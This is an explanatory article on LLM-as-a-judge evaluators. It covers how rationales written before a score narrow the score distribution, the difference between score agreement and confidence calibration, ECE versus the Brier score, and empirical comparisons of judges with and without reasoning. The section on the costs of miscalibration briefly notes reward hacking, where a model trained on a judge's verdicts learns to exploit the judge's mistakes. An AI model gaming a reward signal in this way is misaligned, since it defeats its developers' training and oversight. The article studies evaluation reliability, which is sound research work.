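# Rationales and calibration in LLM evaluators, and the limits of training on self-generated critiques

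## LLM judges, rationales and the two meanings of calibration

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores a text or picks the better of two. Developers use judges where human ratings would be too slow or too expensive, for instance to rank competing models or to supply the reward signal for training a new one. Many judges write a rationale, an explanation of their reasons, before they give the score. The rationale may bring a judge's scores closer to human scores and still leave its confidence unreliable. The literature often blurs this difference because it uses "calibration" to mean both agreement with human scores and reliable confidence.

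### What a judge does

A typical judge is an ordinary chat model whose prompt contains the user's question, one or more responses, the criteria for judging them and sometimes a reference answer. Because the criteria are in the prompt, one model can judge many kinds of task. *JudgeStealer* (2026) contrasts such judges with reward models, which are networks trained to turn a response into a number. A reward model learns its criteria from its training data and usually gives no explanation.

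Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue, and a model answers that air scatters blue light more than red. A pointwise judge scores that one response, say from 1 to 5. It might write, "The cause is right, but the answer doesn't explain why the sky isn't violet. Score: 4." A pairwise judge chooses the better of two responses to the same question. If the other response said that the sky reflects the colour of the sea, the judge might write, "Response A names the real cause, while B repeats a common mistake. Better: A." A listwise judge ranks a whole set of responses.

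In both examples, everything before the score or choice is the rationale. The remarks about violet and about the common mistake are critiques, which are the parts of a rationale that name a particular fault or merit. The final choice of A is the verdict. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model's rationale as the reasoning steps the model produces before its answer. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text so far, so a score depends on the rationale only if the rationale comes first. The judges for programming tasks in *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) also give a rationale before their score or choice.

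Judges can also combine formats. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) ran several pairwise judges that all reasoned first. Some then named the better response, some gave each response its own score and chose the higher, and others used a five-point scale with a tie as the midpoint.

The choice of format can change the result considerably. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge the same 7,000 pairs of responses by scoring each response separately from 0 to 100 and by comparing the two directly. Separate scoring produced ties in 59.8 percent of pairs, compared with 3.9 percent for direct comparison. Where the separate scores tied but the reference labels favoured one response, GPT-5 chose that response in 78.5 percent of direct comparisons, so it could often tell apart responses that it had scored equally.

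Pairwise judging isn't always better, though. Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, asked models which of two recorded conversations had gone better, and two of the smaller models chose whichever came first about 90 percent of the time. This is probably partly because the conversations lasted 25 minutes or more.

### Score agreement and confidence calibration

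Papers on LLM judges use "calibration" to mean either score agreement or confidence calibration. Score agreement is how closely a judge's scores or verdicts match reference scores or labels, which usually come from people. Researchers measure it by accuracy or correlation. Confidence calibration is how closely a judge's confidence matches how often it is right. When a judge is well calibrated in this sense, about 80 percent of the verdicts it gives at 80 percent confidence are correct.

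*Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses "calibration" to mean agreement with human scores. The researchers had GPT-4 draft scoring criteria from examples that human experts had scored, kept the drafts that produced scores correlating best with the experts' scores, and had the model revise those drafts using cases of strong disagreement. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with expert ratings, the average rank correlation rose from 0.493 for GPT-4 without criteria to 0.529. They did not ask GPT-4 how confident it was in its scores. *SLMEval* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in the same way, reporting that leading "calibrated" evaluators correlate weakly, or even negatively, with human judgments on open-ended tasks from real products.

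Züfle and colleagues use "calibration" more narrowly, to mean putting different judges on one scale. They fit a straight-line map from a judge's raw scores to the human scale, using 32 human-rated conversations. The map shifts and stretches the scores but never reorders them, so the judge's rank correlation with people doesn't change.

Agreement with reference labels can also mislead, because a judge can agree fairly well overall and still be poor at choosing among responses to the same prompt. In Landesberg's main test, on 5,000 prompts with four candidate responses each, the judge's scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47, which many teams would accept. But when the judge picked the best of the four, it achieved only 21 percent of the gain over random choice that perfect selection would have brought. The overall correlation came mostly from agreement about which prompts had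 good responses in general. Within a single prompt, the correlation was only 0.27.

In work on confidence, calibration has a different meaning. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, define it as the alignment between a model's predicted confidence and its actual correctness. This alignment can worsen even as score agreement improves. Suppose a pairwise judge is tested on 100 pairs for which the better response is known. With its old prompt, it picks correctly in 70 pairs and states 70 percent confidence every time. With a new prompt, it picks correctly in 75 and states 95 percent every time. The new prompt raises score agreement by five points, but it also widens the gap between confidence and accuracy from zero to 20 points, which anyone who looks only at accuracy will miss when deciding to adopt it.

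Real judges show the same split. Tian and colleagues tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 response pairs in which one response is correct and the other is subtly wrong. R1-Distill-Qwen was slightly more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4 (65.7 against 64.3 percent), but its calibration error was much larger (27.3 against 18.0 points).

Good ranking doesn't guarantee good calibration either, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) argue in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*. Applying a strictly increasing function to a judge's confidences, such as one that turns 0.9 into 0.6 and 0.8 into 0.55, leaves every measure that depends only on the order of the cases unchanged, but it can change the judge's calibration. Afrin and Shihab also stress that calibration is a property of a judge on a particular kind of task. Across eight small judges and eight task types, the Brier score of the raw confidences (lower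 is better) ranged from 0.125 to 0.875, while a judge that always stated 0.5 would score 0.25. Each score comes from only 24 items, so the extremes are noisy.

All of this assumes that a verdict is either right or wrong. For a 1-to-5 score, someone must first define what counts as right, such as an exact match with the human score. For questions of taste, *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes another target, the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer response B. If people split 80 to 20 in favour of B, the ideal judge gives a probability of 0.8. A judge that chooses B with certainty is wrong about the split, even though it has picked the response most people prefer.

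### ECE and the Brier score

Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts judgments into groups (bins) of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps by group size. With $N$ judgments, of which $n_m$ fall in bin $m$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the judgment was right and 0 if it was wrong:

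$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. Here are ten invented judgments.

| Judgments | Stated confidence | Outcome | Squared difference, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 6 to 8 | 0.8 | right | 0.04 |
| 9 and 10 | 0.8 | wrong | 0.64 |

In the 0.9 group the judge was right every time, so the gap is 0.1. In the 0.8 group it was right three times in five, so the gap is 0.2. Each group holds half the judgments, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. The Brier score is (5 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.145.

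The ECE depends on where the bins lie. With just two bins, below and above 0.5, all ten judgments fall in the upper bin. Their average confidence is 0.85 and their accuracy is 0.8, so the ECE drops to 0.05 although the judge hasn't changed, because the underconfidence in one group cancels part of the overconfidence in the other. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) use ten equal bins for ECE in *ConfidenceBench*, a test of how well models' confidence predicts whether their own answers are right. They warn that the result is sensitive to the choice of bins, and they rely mainly on the Brier score.

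The Brier score has another advantage, which is that it rewards honesty. Let $q$ be the true probability that a verdict is right and $p$ the probability the judge states. The expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[(p-y)^2] = q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$
$$= (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term doesn't contain $p$, so the judge can only affect the first, which is smallest when $p = q$. If the true probability is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, stating 0.9 gives 0.25, and stating 1 gives 0.30. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) uses the same 0.7 example and points out that accuracy is not a proper score. A judge that states 0.7 and one that states 0.99 choose the same response, so they get the same accuracy.

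A worse problem with ECE than its bins is that it can reward a judge for giving uninformative confidence scores. Suppose the judge in the table gives the same ten verdicts but states a confidence of 0.8, its average accuracy, every time. All ten verdicts now fall into one group with confidence 0.8 and accuracy 0.8, so the ECE drops from 0.15 to zero. (On fresh cases it would be near zero, because accuracy varies from sample to sample.) But the judge's confidence no longer separates the five safe verdicts from the five shaky ones, and its Brier score worsens from 0.145 to 0.16.

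*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) illustrates the point with weather forecasts. A forecaster who announces the long-run average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but people who follow the forecast will carry an umbrella either every day or never. The forecasts lack sharpness, meaning that they don't vary from day to day as the real chances do.

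A formula in *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) splits the Brier score into exactly these parts. Group the judgments by stated confidence $p_k$, and let $a_k$ be the accuracy in group $k$, which holds $n_k$ judgments:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k - a_k)^2 + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,a_k(1-a_k)$$

The first sum measures miscalibration. The second, which the paper calls refinement, is small when the confidence levels separate right verdicts from wrong ones, so that each group's accuracy is near 0 or 1. The judge in the table scores 0.025 + 0.12, and the judge that always states 0.8 scores 0 + 0.16.

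The disagreement between the measures turns up in real experiments too. Li and colleagues compared several ways of getting probabilities out of one small model, Gemma-2-9B. Temperature scaling, which corrects the model's probabilities with a single number fitted to labelled data, gave an ECE of 0.083. Training the model with a reward based on the Brier score gave a slightly worse ECE, 0.088, but a much better Brier score, 0.095 against 0.122, and agreement with the majority label rose from 81 to 87 percent. On ECE alone one would choose the weaker judge. (The "majority" here was a Gemini model that voted under randomly assigned personas, so the figures describe a simulated public.)

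The Brier score shouldn't be used alone either, since it mixes calibration with accuracy. A judge that is right 95 percent of the time and always claims certainty scores 0.05. A judge that is right 70 percent of the time and always states 0.7 scores 0.21, which is worse, even though only the second judge's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Small differences in the score also need careful interpretation. ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that the most accurate of their 15 models was not the best calibrated, but they base this on two Brier scores that both round to 0.103. Their firmer finding is that five of the models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options and stating 25 percent. Reporting accuracy, ECE and the Brier score together is far more informative than reporting any one of them.

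### Reading a judge's confidence

The formulas require a value of $p$, and there are four common ways to get one from the judge.

The simplest method is to ask the judge to state its confidence as a number along with its verdict. This works with any model, including those available only through a paid API. ffrench-Constant and colleagues caution that this number may partly reflect the wording of the prompt and the model's tendency to follow instructions, not only its real uncertainty.

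Token probabilities give a measure of the judge's confidence without asking the judge to state it. Before the judge writes "A" or "B", the network assigns each a probability, and the larger of the two serves as the confidence. On a 1-to-5 scale, the probabilities of the possible scores form the judge's score distribution. These probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) also reports that they cluster above 0.999 when the judge has to answer in a structured data format. In the three Qwen3.5 models tested, they tended to be higher on wrong verdicts than on right ones.

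The vote-share method comes from self-consistency. It samples several judgments of the same input with some randomness, takes the majority verdict, and uses that verdict's share of the votes as the confidence. If eight of ten votes are for A, the confidence is 0.8. Tian and colleagues used ten samples per case, so each judgment takes about ten times as much computation.

The fourth way is to train a linear probe, a small model that predicts from the judge's internal activations whether a verdict is right. The probe learns from verdicts already known to be right or wrong.

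These readings can differ sharply, and which one is better calibrated depends on the judge. Radharapu and colleagues tested several judges on the same pairs with human preferences. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge, ECE was 0.121 for stated confidence and 0.223 for majority vote share. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the order was reversed, with 0.194 for stated confidence and 0.065 for vote share. A calibration figure therefore describes a judge together with the method used to read its confidence, and it means little if a paper doesn't report that method.

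### Training methods

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make each token of a target output more probable given the input. For a judge, the target might be a rationale followed by a score.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes a preferred and a rejected output for the same input and trains the model to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. When the model is a judge, the outputs are two judgments of the same text. In methods such as Self-Rationalization, the judge writes both.

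Reinforcement learning gives each of the model's own outputs a numerical reward and adjusts the weights to make higher-reward outputs more likely. For a judge, the usual reward is 1 if the verdict matches a label and 0 if it doesn't.

A reward of that kind ignores confidence, because a correct verdict gets 1 whether the judge stated 60 percent or 99. Li and colleagues include confidence in the reward. Their judge states a probability $p$ that response B is better and gets a reward of $1-(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the label favours B and 0 otherwise. If the output contains no readable number, the reward is 0. By the algebra above, the judge does best on average when it states the true probability. Each training pair has only one yes-or-no label, which can't show an 80-to-20 split, but if the labels favour B in about 80 percent of many similar pairs, stating 0.8 gives the highest average reward.

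### What miscalibration costs

A team that filters training data with a judge might keep every example the judge approves with at least 90 percent confidence and expect about one in ten to be bad. If the judge is right in only 70 percent of those cases, three in ten are bad, and the team cannot tell from the filtered data. Tian and colleagues note that a filter that relies on misleading confidence also throws away good examples.

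When a judge's verdicts serve as rewards for training another model, each wrong verdict pushes that model toward the wrong behaviour. With enough wrong verdicts, the model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. Radharapu and colleagues suggest giving uncertain verdicts less weight. That helps only if the errors are among the uncertain verdicts, because an error made at 95 percent confidence keeps nearly its full weight.

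A judge's confidence can also decide which cases go to human reviewers. Suppose a company sends a case to a reviewer whenever the judge's confidence falls below 90 percent, and the judge states 95 percent confidence on 8,000 cases. The company expects about 400 mistakes among those unreviewed cases, but if the judge's accuracy on them is actually 75 percent, there are about 2,000. If the judge is underconfident, reviewers spend time on cases it had already judged correctly.

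A team with some human labels can use a judge's uncertainty score without assuming it is accurate. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), the judge gives a verdict only when its uncertainty is below a threshold. Otherwise it searches the web for evidence and tries again, and if its uncertainty is still too high, the case goes to a person. The method uses human labels on a separate set of cases to set the threshold so that, with high probability, the error rate among the judge's verdicts stays under a limit the user has chosen. The uncertainty score only has to rank the cases roughly correctly, because the labels determine the threshold. The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones, so a team that moves the judge to a different task needs fresh labels.

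## How a rationale written before the score changes the score

When an LLM judge writes a rationale before its score, the score depends on both the prompt and the rationale. Another run on the same prompt may produce a different rationale and, with it, a different score. A rationale can give the score a better basis, but it can also make the score look more certain than it is.

### The score as a sum over rationales

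Let $x$ be the prompt, including the response under judgment, $r$ a rationale and $s$ a score. The probability that the judge gives score $s$ is

$$p(s\mid x)=\sum_r p(r\mid x)\,p(s\mid x,r)$$

$p(r\mid x)$ is the probability that the judge writes rationale $r$ given prompt $x$, and $p(s\mid x,r)$ is the probability that it gives score $s$ given the prompt and that rationale. Their product is the probability of reaching $s$ by way of $r$. Summing this product over every rationale the judge could have written gives the judge's full score distribution.

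Computing this sum exactly is infeasible because even a 50-token rationale has too many possible wordings. It is easy to estimate by sampling several rationales and averaging the score probabilities that follow each one. Self-consistency estimates the same distribution more crudely, by sampling one score after each rationale and counting how often each score appears.

A judge that scores immediately also has a score distribution, but this direct distribution may differ from the full one because the prompt asks only for a score and the judge can't first write down anything it might notice.

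### What a rationale adds

Suppose a response says 17 × 24 = 418. A judge that gives only a score has to catch the mistake while computing a single token. A judge that first writes "17 × 24 is 408, so the result is wrong" has the correct product in its text when it reaches the score, which makes a low score far more likely. A rationale can also bring in the scoring criteria. If the prompt asks for accuracy and brevity, the judge can first assess the response on each, and the score then depends on those assessments as well as on a general impression.

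How much reasoning before the score helps depends on the task. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters as pairwise judges, with reasoning switched on and off. Because each model had the same weights in both conditions, differences in accuracy came from the reasoning. Reasoning improved accuracy most in mathematics and coding. On safety and knowledge questions, it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy, and it always used more computation.

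The individual cases suggest why. Reasoning helped when the judge had to check intermediate steps. It changed little when the better response was obvious on the surface, and it did harm when the judge brought in irrelevant considerations.

A rationale also adds less when the prompt already describes a good response. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4o score responses from BIGGEN-Bench, a collection of open-ended tasks with hand-written scoring criteria. They removed the criteria, the reference answer or both from the prompt, and measured how well the average of five sampled scores correlated with human scores.

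| The prompt contains | Score only | Rationale, then score |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.664 | 0.666 |
| Criteria only | 0.641 | 0.638 |
| Reference answer only | 0.570 | 0.591 |
| Neither | 0.422 | 0.487 |

The rationale made almost no difference when the prompt included criteria. It raised the correlation by 0.065 when the prompt had neither criteria nor a reference answer, presumably because the judge had to infer what to look for. That was only a small part of the correlation lost by leaving them out. A team that can write down its criteria gains much more from doing so than from asking for a rationale.

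### What one rationale leaves out

Suppose a judge scores an answer that contains a factual error. With probability 0.4 its rationale finds the error, and the judge then gives a score of 2 nine times in ten and 4 otherwise. With probability 0.6 the rationale misses the error, and the judge gives 4 nine times in ten and 2 otherwise. The full distribution is

$$p(4\mid x)=0.4\times 0.1+0.6\times 0.9=0.58$$
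$$p(2\mid x)=0.4\times 0.9+0.6\times 0.1=0.42$$

After any single rationale, the judge puts 90 percent probability on one score, either 2 or 4, so the overall split of 58 to 42 isn't visible. Two independent runs of this judge would give different scores 49 percent of the time (2 × 0.58 × 0.42). Someone relying on the 90 percent figure would expect them to differ only 18 percent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

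The variance of the score shows how much is missing. It splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(s\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_r\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(s\mid x,r)\bigr]+\operatorname{Var}_r\bigl(\mathbb{E}[s\mid x,r]\bigr)$$

The first term is the average variance within a rationale, which is the uncertainty in the score that remains after the judge has written its reasons. The second is the variance between rationales, which measures how much their expected scores differ.

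In the example the two scores are 2 points apart, so the total variance is 2² × 0.58 × 0.42 = 0.97. Given either rationale, the variance is 2² × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36. The expected score is 2.2 after a rationale that finds the error and 3.8 after one that misses it, so the variance between rationales is 1.6² × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.61. This is almost two thirds of the total, and the score distribution after a single rationale leaves it out.

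A narrow distribution can be appropriate, because good reasoning should remove doubt. A more careful judge that found the error 95 percent of the time, but was otherwise identical, would put 86 percent of its full distribution on score 2, and the variance between its rationales would be 0.12 instead of 0.61. After any single rationale, however, both judges would put 90 percent on one score, with a variance of 0.36. We therefore can't use the score probabilities after one rationale to distinguish the careful judge from the erratic one.

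If a team samples five rationales and averages the expected scores that follow, the standard error for the erratic judge is √(0.61/5), or about 0.35 points. If the team sees only the sampled scores, not their probabilities, the standard error rises to √(0.97/5), or about 0.44, because the variance within rationales adds noise. More samples reduce this error but don't correct the judge, because the average still weights each rationale by how likely the judge is to write it, and in the example the more likely rationale is wrong.

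Yamauchi and colleagues found that the mean of five sampled scores correlated better with human scores than the score from greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token and so produces the same rationale on every run. For GPT-4o with rationales, the correlation rose from 0.635 to 0.666, and for Llama-3.1-70B it rose from 0.593 to 0.641. Taking the majority score gave smaller gains, because it reduces a mix of 4s and 5s to one or the other.

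But these gains can't all come from disagreement between rationales. GPT-4o improved about as much when it wrote no rationale, from 0.636 to 0.664. Its sampled scores were also very consistent. Yamauchi and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. When the prompt included criteria and a reference answer, alpha was 0.908 with rationales and 0.912 without. When the prompt included neither, rationales raised alpha from 0.833 to 0.896. The variance between rationales was therefore probably much smaller for this judge than in the example above.

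### Measurements of the lost spread

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how a rationale changes the spread of the scores. They tested GPT-4o and three smaller open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and the specialised judge Prometheus-2-7B. Each judge worked in three formats: scoring two responses from 1 to 9 in separate prompts, scoring both in one prompt, and naming the better one. In half of the runs, the judge wrote a brief explanation first.

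The test material was 2,985 response pairs from RewardBench, whose four parts cover chat, hard chat questions, safety and reasoning, and 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which all the human raters agreed. For two of the judges, the researchers reported the average standard deviation of the score distribution, after rescaling every scale to run from 0 to 1. These are the RewardBench figures:

| Judge | Format | With rationale | Without |
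|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Separate scores | 0.039 | 0.103 |
| GPT-4o | Both scores in one prompt | 0.042 | 0.066 |
| GPT-4o | Choice of the better | 0.002 | 0.065 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Separate scores | 0.060 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both scores in one prompt | 0.054 | 0.106 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Choice of the better | 0.215 | 0.318 |

The spread was smaller with a rationale in every row, and also on MT-Bench. On the original nine-point scale, GPT-4o's standard deviation for separate scores fell from about 0.8 points to 0.3. When GPT-4o chose between two responses, the spread after a rationale corresponds to a probability of more than 99.999 percent for one of them.

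The judges wrote their rationales with greedy decoding, so the "with rationale" column shows the spread of scores after a single rationale. The other column shows the spread when a judge scores directly, without a rationale. A judge's scores are less spread out after it has written its rationale. Wang and colleagues did not sample other rationales, so the comparison doesn't measure how much of the spread those would have restored.

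They also compared two ways of turning a score distribution into a judgment, using either the most likely score or the expected score (the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities). The expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases across the four judges, three formats, both prompts and five datasets.

The main reason is ties. Suppose one response has the 58 to 42 split from the example, and another has 90 percent on score 4 and 10 percent on score 2. Their most likely scores tie at 4, but their expected scores are 3.16 and 3.8. When the judges scored RewardBench responses separately and without a rationale, the most likely scores tied in 17 percent of pairs for GPT-4o and 35 percent for Llama. On those pairs, the expected scores were still 72 and 69 percent accurate, whereas a tie counts as 50 percent.

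The same holds for a judge that answers yes or no. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses the probability of "yes" as its baseline rather than the sampled answer, because sampling loses most of the information about how the cases rank.

Writing a rationale first reduced the expected score's advantage over the most likely score, as it should if that advantage comes from using the spread, which the rationale removes. With separate scoring on RewardBench, dropping the rationale raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for the expected score but only 1.4 points for the most likely score. Across both scoring formats, the expected score was more accurate without a rationale in 30 of 40 cases.

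But most of that gain came from the small judges. Removing the rationale raised Prometheus from 64.6 to 75.2 percent and Llama from 72.7 to 79.3, but GPT-4o only from 87.4 to 88.0. Wang and colleagues attribute the harm to the judge committing to one line of reasoning. That fits the loss of spread, but GPT-4o lost more of its spread than Llama did, and the rationale lowered its result by only 0.6 points. The small judges may have done worse partly because a weak judge more often writes a mistaken rationale and then follows it.

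When the judges had to name the better response, the result was the opposite for the small models, which were more accurate with a rationale. On RewardBench, Llama's accuracy was 74.2 percent with a rationale and 68.6 percent without. On MT-Bench, Prometheus's accuracy was 75.4 percent with a rationale and 33.4 percent without, well below chance. GPT-4o did better without a rationale on RewardBench and better with one on MT-Bench.

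Wang and colleagues explain that a direct comparison demands more of a judge, so a small model gains more from reasoning than it loses from the reduced spread. Another of their results supports this. When Prometheus scored both MT-Bench responses in one prompt, it reached 80.9 percent without any rationale, perhaps because giving each response its own score already breaks the comparison into steps.

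On all three data sets, GPT-4o ranked whole lists of responses more accurately when it wrote the ranking immediately than when it first compared every pair. On RM-Bench, for example, its accuracy was 69.9 percent without the comparisons and 62.4 percent with them.

All of these results come from one prompt per format, short explanations, and models without special training in long reasoning. Writing a rationale first might help more with a better prompt or a model that has such training.

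### Evidence from newer judges

Several 2026 studies test some of these findings on newer models. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) tested six small judges, including Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B, on five scales from 1–3 to 1–100. They confirmed the advantage of the expected score, which in most runs correlated better with human scores than the most likely score did. They did not compare judges with and without rationales.

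In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, judge whether answers to 600 very hard questions were correct, with low or medium reasoning effort. On average, accuracy differed by only 0.1 percentage points. But changing the effort changed 2 percent of all verdicts, and 13.5 percent of verdicts on the 47 questions that divided the judges most.

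Every model reasoned to some extent, so this result doesn't show that reasoning is useless to such judges. A rationale also had little to add, because the prompt included the verified correct answer and average accuracy was 96.5 percent. The correct labels for most questions came from the judges' own near-unanimous verdicts, which makes differences between settings even harder to detect.

*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) includes judges without reasoning. The judges assessed how far AI agents had got with tasks on a computer, and they generally did better with more reasoning effort. But some did better with no reasoning than with a little. The paper suggests this may be because a small token budget cuts the reasoning off before it is finished. If so, a very short rationale could be the worst choice, because the score depends on an unfinished argument.

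None of these studies measured the spread of the same judge's scores with and without a rationale, so the figures in the table above, from two models released in 2024, may not hold for current judges. However, experiments on other tasks suggest that the narrowing is a general effect of reasoning. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) tracked how uncertain two open reasoning models were about the final answer as they reasoned. The uncertainty stayed high for a while, dropped sharply, and then stayed low. A judge that follows the same pattern would settle on a score at some point in its rationale, and the rest of the rationale would hardly change it.

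A further experiment, in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), separates the two factors in the sum. The researchers gave seven open reasoning models questions about how sentences relate, such as whether one follows from another. Many of the questions are ambiguous, and 100 people had answered each one. The researchers inserted one model's reasoning into another model's text and let the second model answer. This keeps $r$ fixed and changes the model that computes $p(s\mid x,r)$.

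On one of the three data sets, the reasoning text determined which answer a model ranked first, but the model largely determined how the remaining probability was spread. The choice of reasoning text accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation in accuracy, so models that read the same reasoning were almost equally accurate. For how closely the probabilities matched the spread of human answers, the reasoning text accounted for only 9 percent of the variation, and the model that read it accounted for 83 percent.

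When the researchers cut the reasoning off halfway, it accounted for only 4 percent of the variation in accuracy, compared with 65 percent when they cut it off nine tenths of the way through. Most of its influence came late, and the researchers think this is because such texts usually end by stating their conclusion. A judge's rationale that ends with "so this deserves a 4" may determine the score in the same way, regardless of any doubts it raised earlier.

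In the same experiment, however, each model's own reasoning moved its probabilities closer to the spread of human answers in 19 of 21 combinations of model and data set. One Qwen model moved closer on a data set even though its accuracy there fell from 69 to 64 percent. A model that answers directly can spread probability over the wrong options, and reasoning may then remove uncertainty that no human shared. A smaller spread after a rationale therefore does not by itself show that a judge's scores are worse or its confidence less reliable.

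### Whether the score or the reasons come first

If the judge writes the score before the rationale, the probability of producing both is

$$p(s,r\mid x)=p(s\mid x)\,p(r\mid x,s)$$

When a judge writes its score before its rationale, the score depends only on the prompt, while the rationale depends on both the prompt and the score and can't change the score. If the judge has drawn a 4 from a distribution with 58 percent on 4 and 42 percent on 2, it will then explain why the response deserves a 4. Wang and colleagues point out that such a rationale doesn't reflect the scores the judge didn't choose, and suggest writing several rationales, each for a different score.

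In *LLM as a Scorer*, Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024) tested how much the order matters by having four GPT models rate 25 sets of machine-written dialogues that contained faults such as repetition or contradictions. The scale ran from 1 for no issues to 10 for severe problems. In one output format, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 gave an average score of 5.34 when it wrote its reasons first, 3.26 when it wrote the score first, and 3.13 when it gave no reasons. Reasons written after the score made almost no difference, as the formula predicts, but reasons written before it added about two points.

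The prompt also included special rules, such as prioritizing the number of issues over their impact. In a smaller test without these rules, on a single set of dialogues, most scores were lower and the order of rationale and score mattered less. This suggests that the model applied the rules more fully once it had written out the issues.

The effect isn't universal, though. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 gave almost the same average score in both orders, 7.54 with reasons first and 7.69 with the score first. Whether the prompt asked for reasons at all mattered more for that model. Asking for reasons after the score raised its average from 6.74 to 7.69 in one output format and lowered it from 8.18 to 7.55 in another. The instruction to write a rationale is part of the prompt, so it can influence the score even when the rationale itself comes too late to do so.

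The study didn't compare the scores with human ratings, so it doesn't show which order is better. Current evaluators use both. In *AutoSec-RAN* (2026), which tests models on the security of mobile networks, the judge gives four scores and then a short rationale. The paper says it keeps reasoning out of the output so that the rationale can't influence the scores. In *CALM* (2026), the judge rates mathematical reasoning and writes one sentence of rationale before the scores.

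The order of the visible output may matter less than it seems for reasoning models, because they usually write a long reasoning text, often hidden from the user, before they answer. Even if the answer begins with the score, the score depends on that text, so a team that wants the direct distribution has to switch the reasoning off.

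## Measured calibration with and without rationales

Few studies have tested whether the narrower spread of scores after a rationale makes a judge's confidence more or less accurate. Testing this requires comparing the judge's confidence with labels, both with and without a rationale. Most of the evidence comes from models that answer questions rather than judge answers, and in those experiments reasoning sometimes improves calibration and sometimes worsens it.

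### A judge that states its confidence

Li and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They asked two small models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, for the probability that response B was better than response A, either immediately or after reasoning. Neither model had extra training for the task. The 1,000 test prompts came from JudgeLM, a collection of everyday instructions with responses from 11 open models. The labels came from ten persona votes per pair by Gemini-2.5-Flash.

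| Judge | Reasoning | ECE | Brier score | Agreement with majority label | Same verdict after swapping A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | no | 0.118 | 0.162 | 77.7% | 73.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | yes | 0.087 | 0.145 | 78.9% | 80.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | no | 0.185 | 0.228 | 67.2% | 49.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | yes | 0.169 | 0.197 | 72.4% | 64.0% |

Reasoning improved every measure for both judges. Gemma's agreement rose by only 1.2 points, while its ECE fell by about a quarter. Qwen's agreement rose by 5.2 points, but its ECE fell by less than a tenth, and a difference that small could be chance on 1,000 pairs.

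The last column suggests that some of the improvement came from the judge changing its verdict less often when the two responses swapped positions. When a verdict changes this way, one of the two must be wrong, however confident the judge was in both. Without reasoning, Qwen changed its verdict on half the pairs.

The researchers also had each judge reason ten times and used the vote share as its confidence. This gave an ECE of 0.140 for Gemma and 0.217 for Qwen, worse than the confidence the judges stated after a single round of reasoning. Increasing the number of samples to thirty barely helped. A likely reason is that a judge can give the same answer every time even when the voters who supplied the labels are divided. If seven in ten voters prefer B and the judge notices B's advantage every time, B gets all the judge's votes and the confidence is 1.0 instead of 0.7.

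The main weakness of this experiment is that its labels are Gemini's votes. Gemini wrote a brief rationale with each vote, so a small judge that reasons may come closer to Gemini's way of judging without coming closer to people's.

### Training a judge to state probabilities

Li and colleagues then trained both judges on Gemini's votes. Supervised fine-tuning used 5,000 prompts with ten votes each and taught the judges to state the share of votes for B. In one version, the target text also included reasoning before the share.

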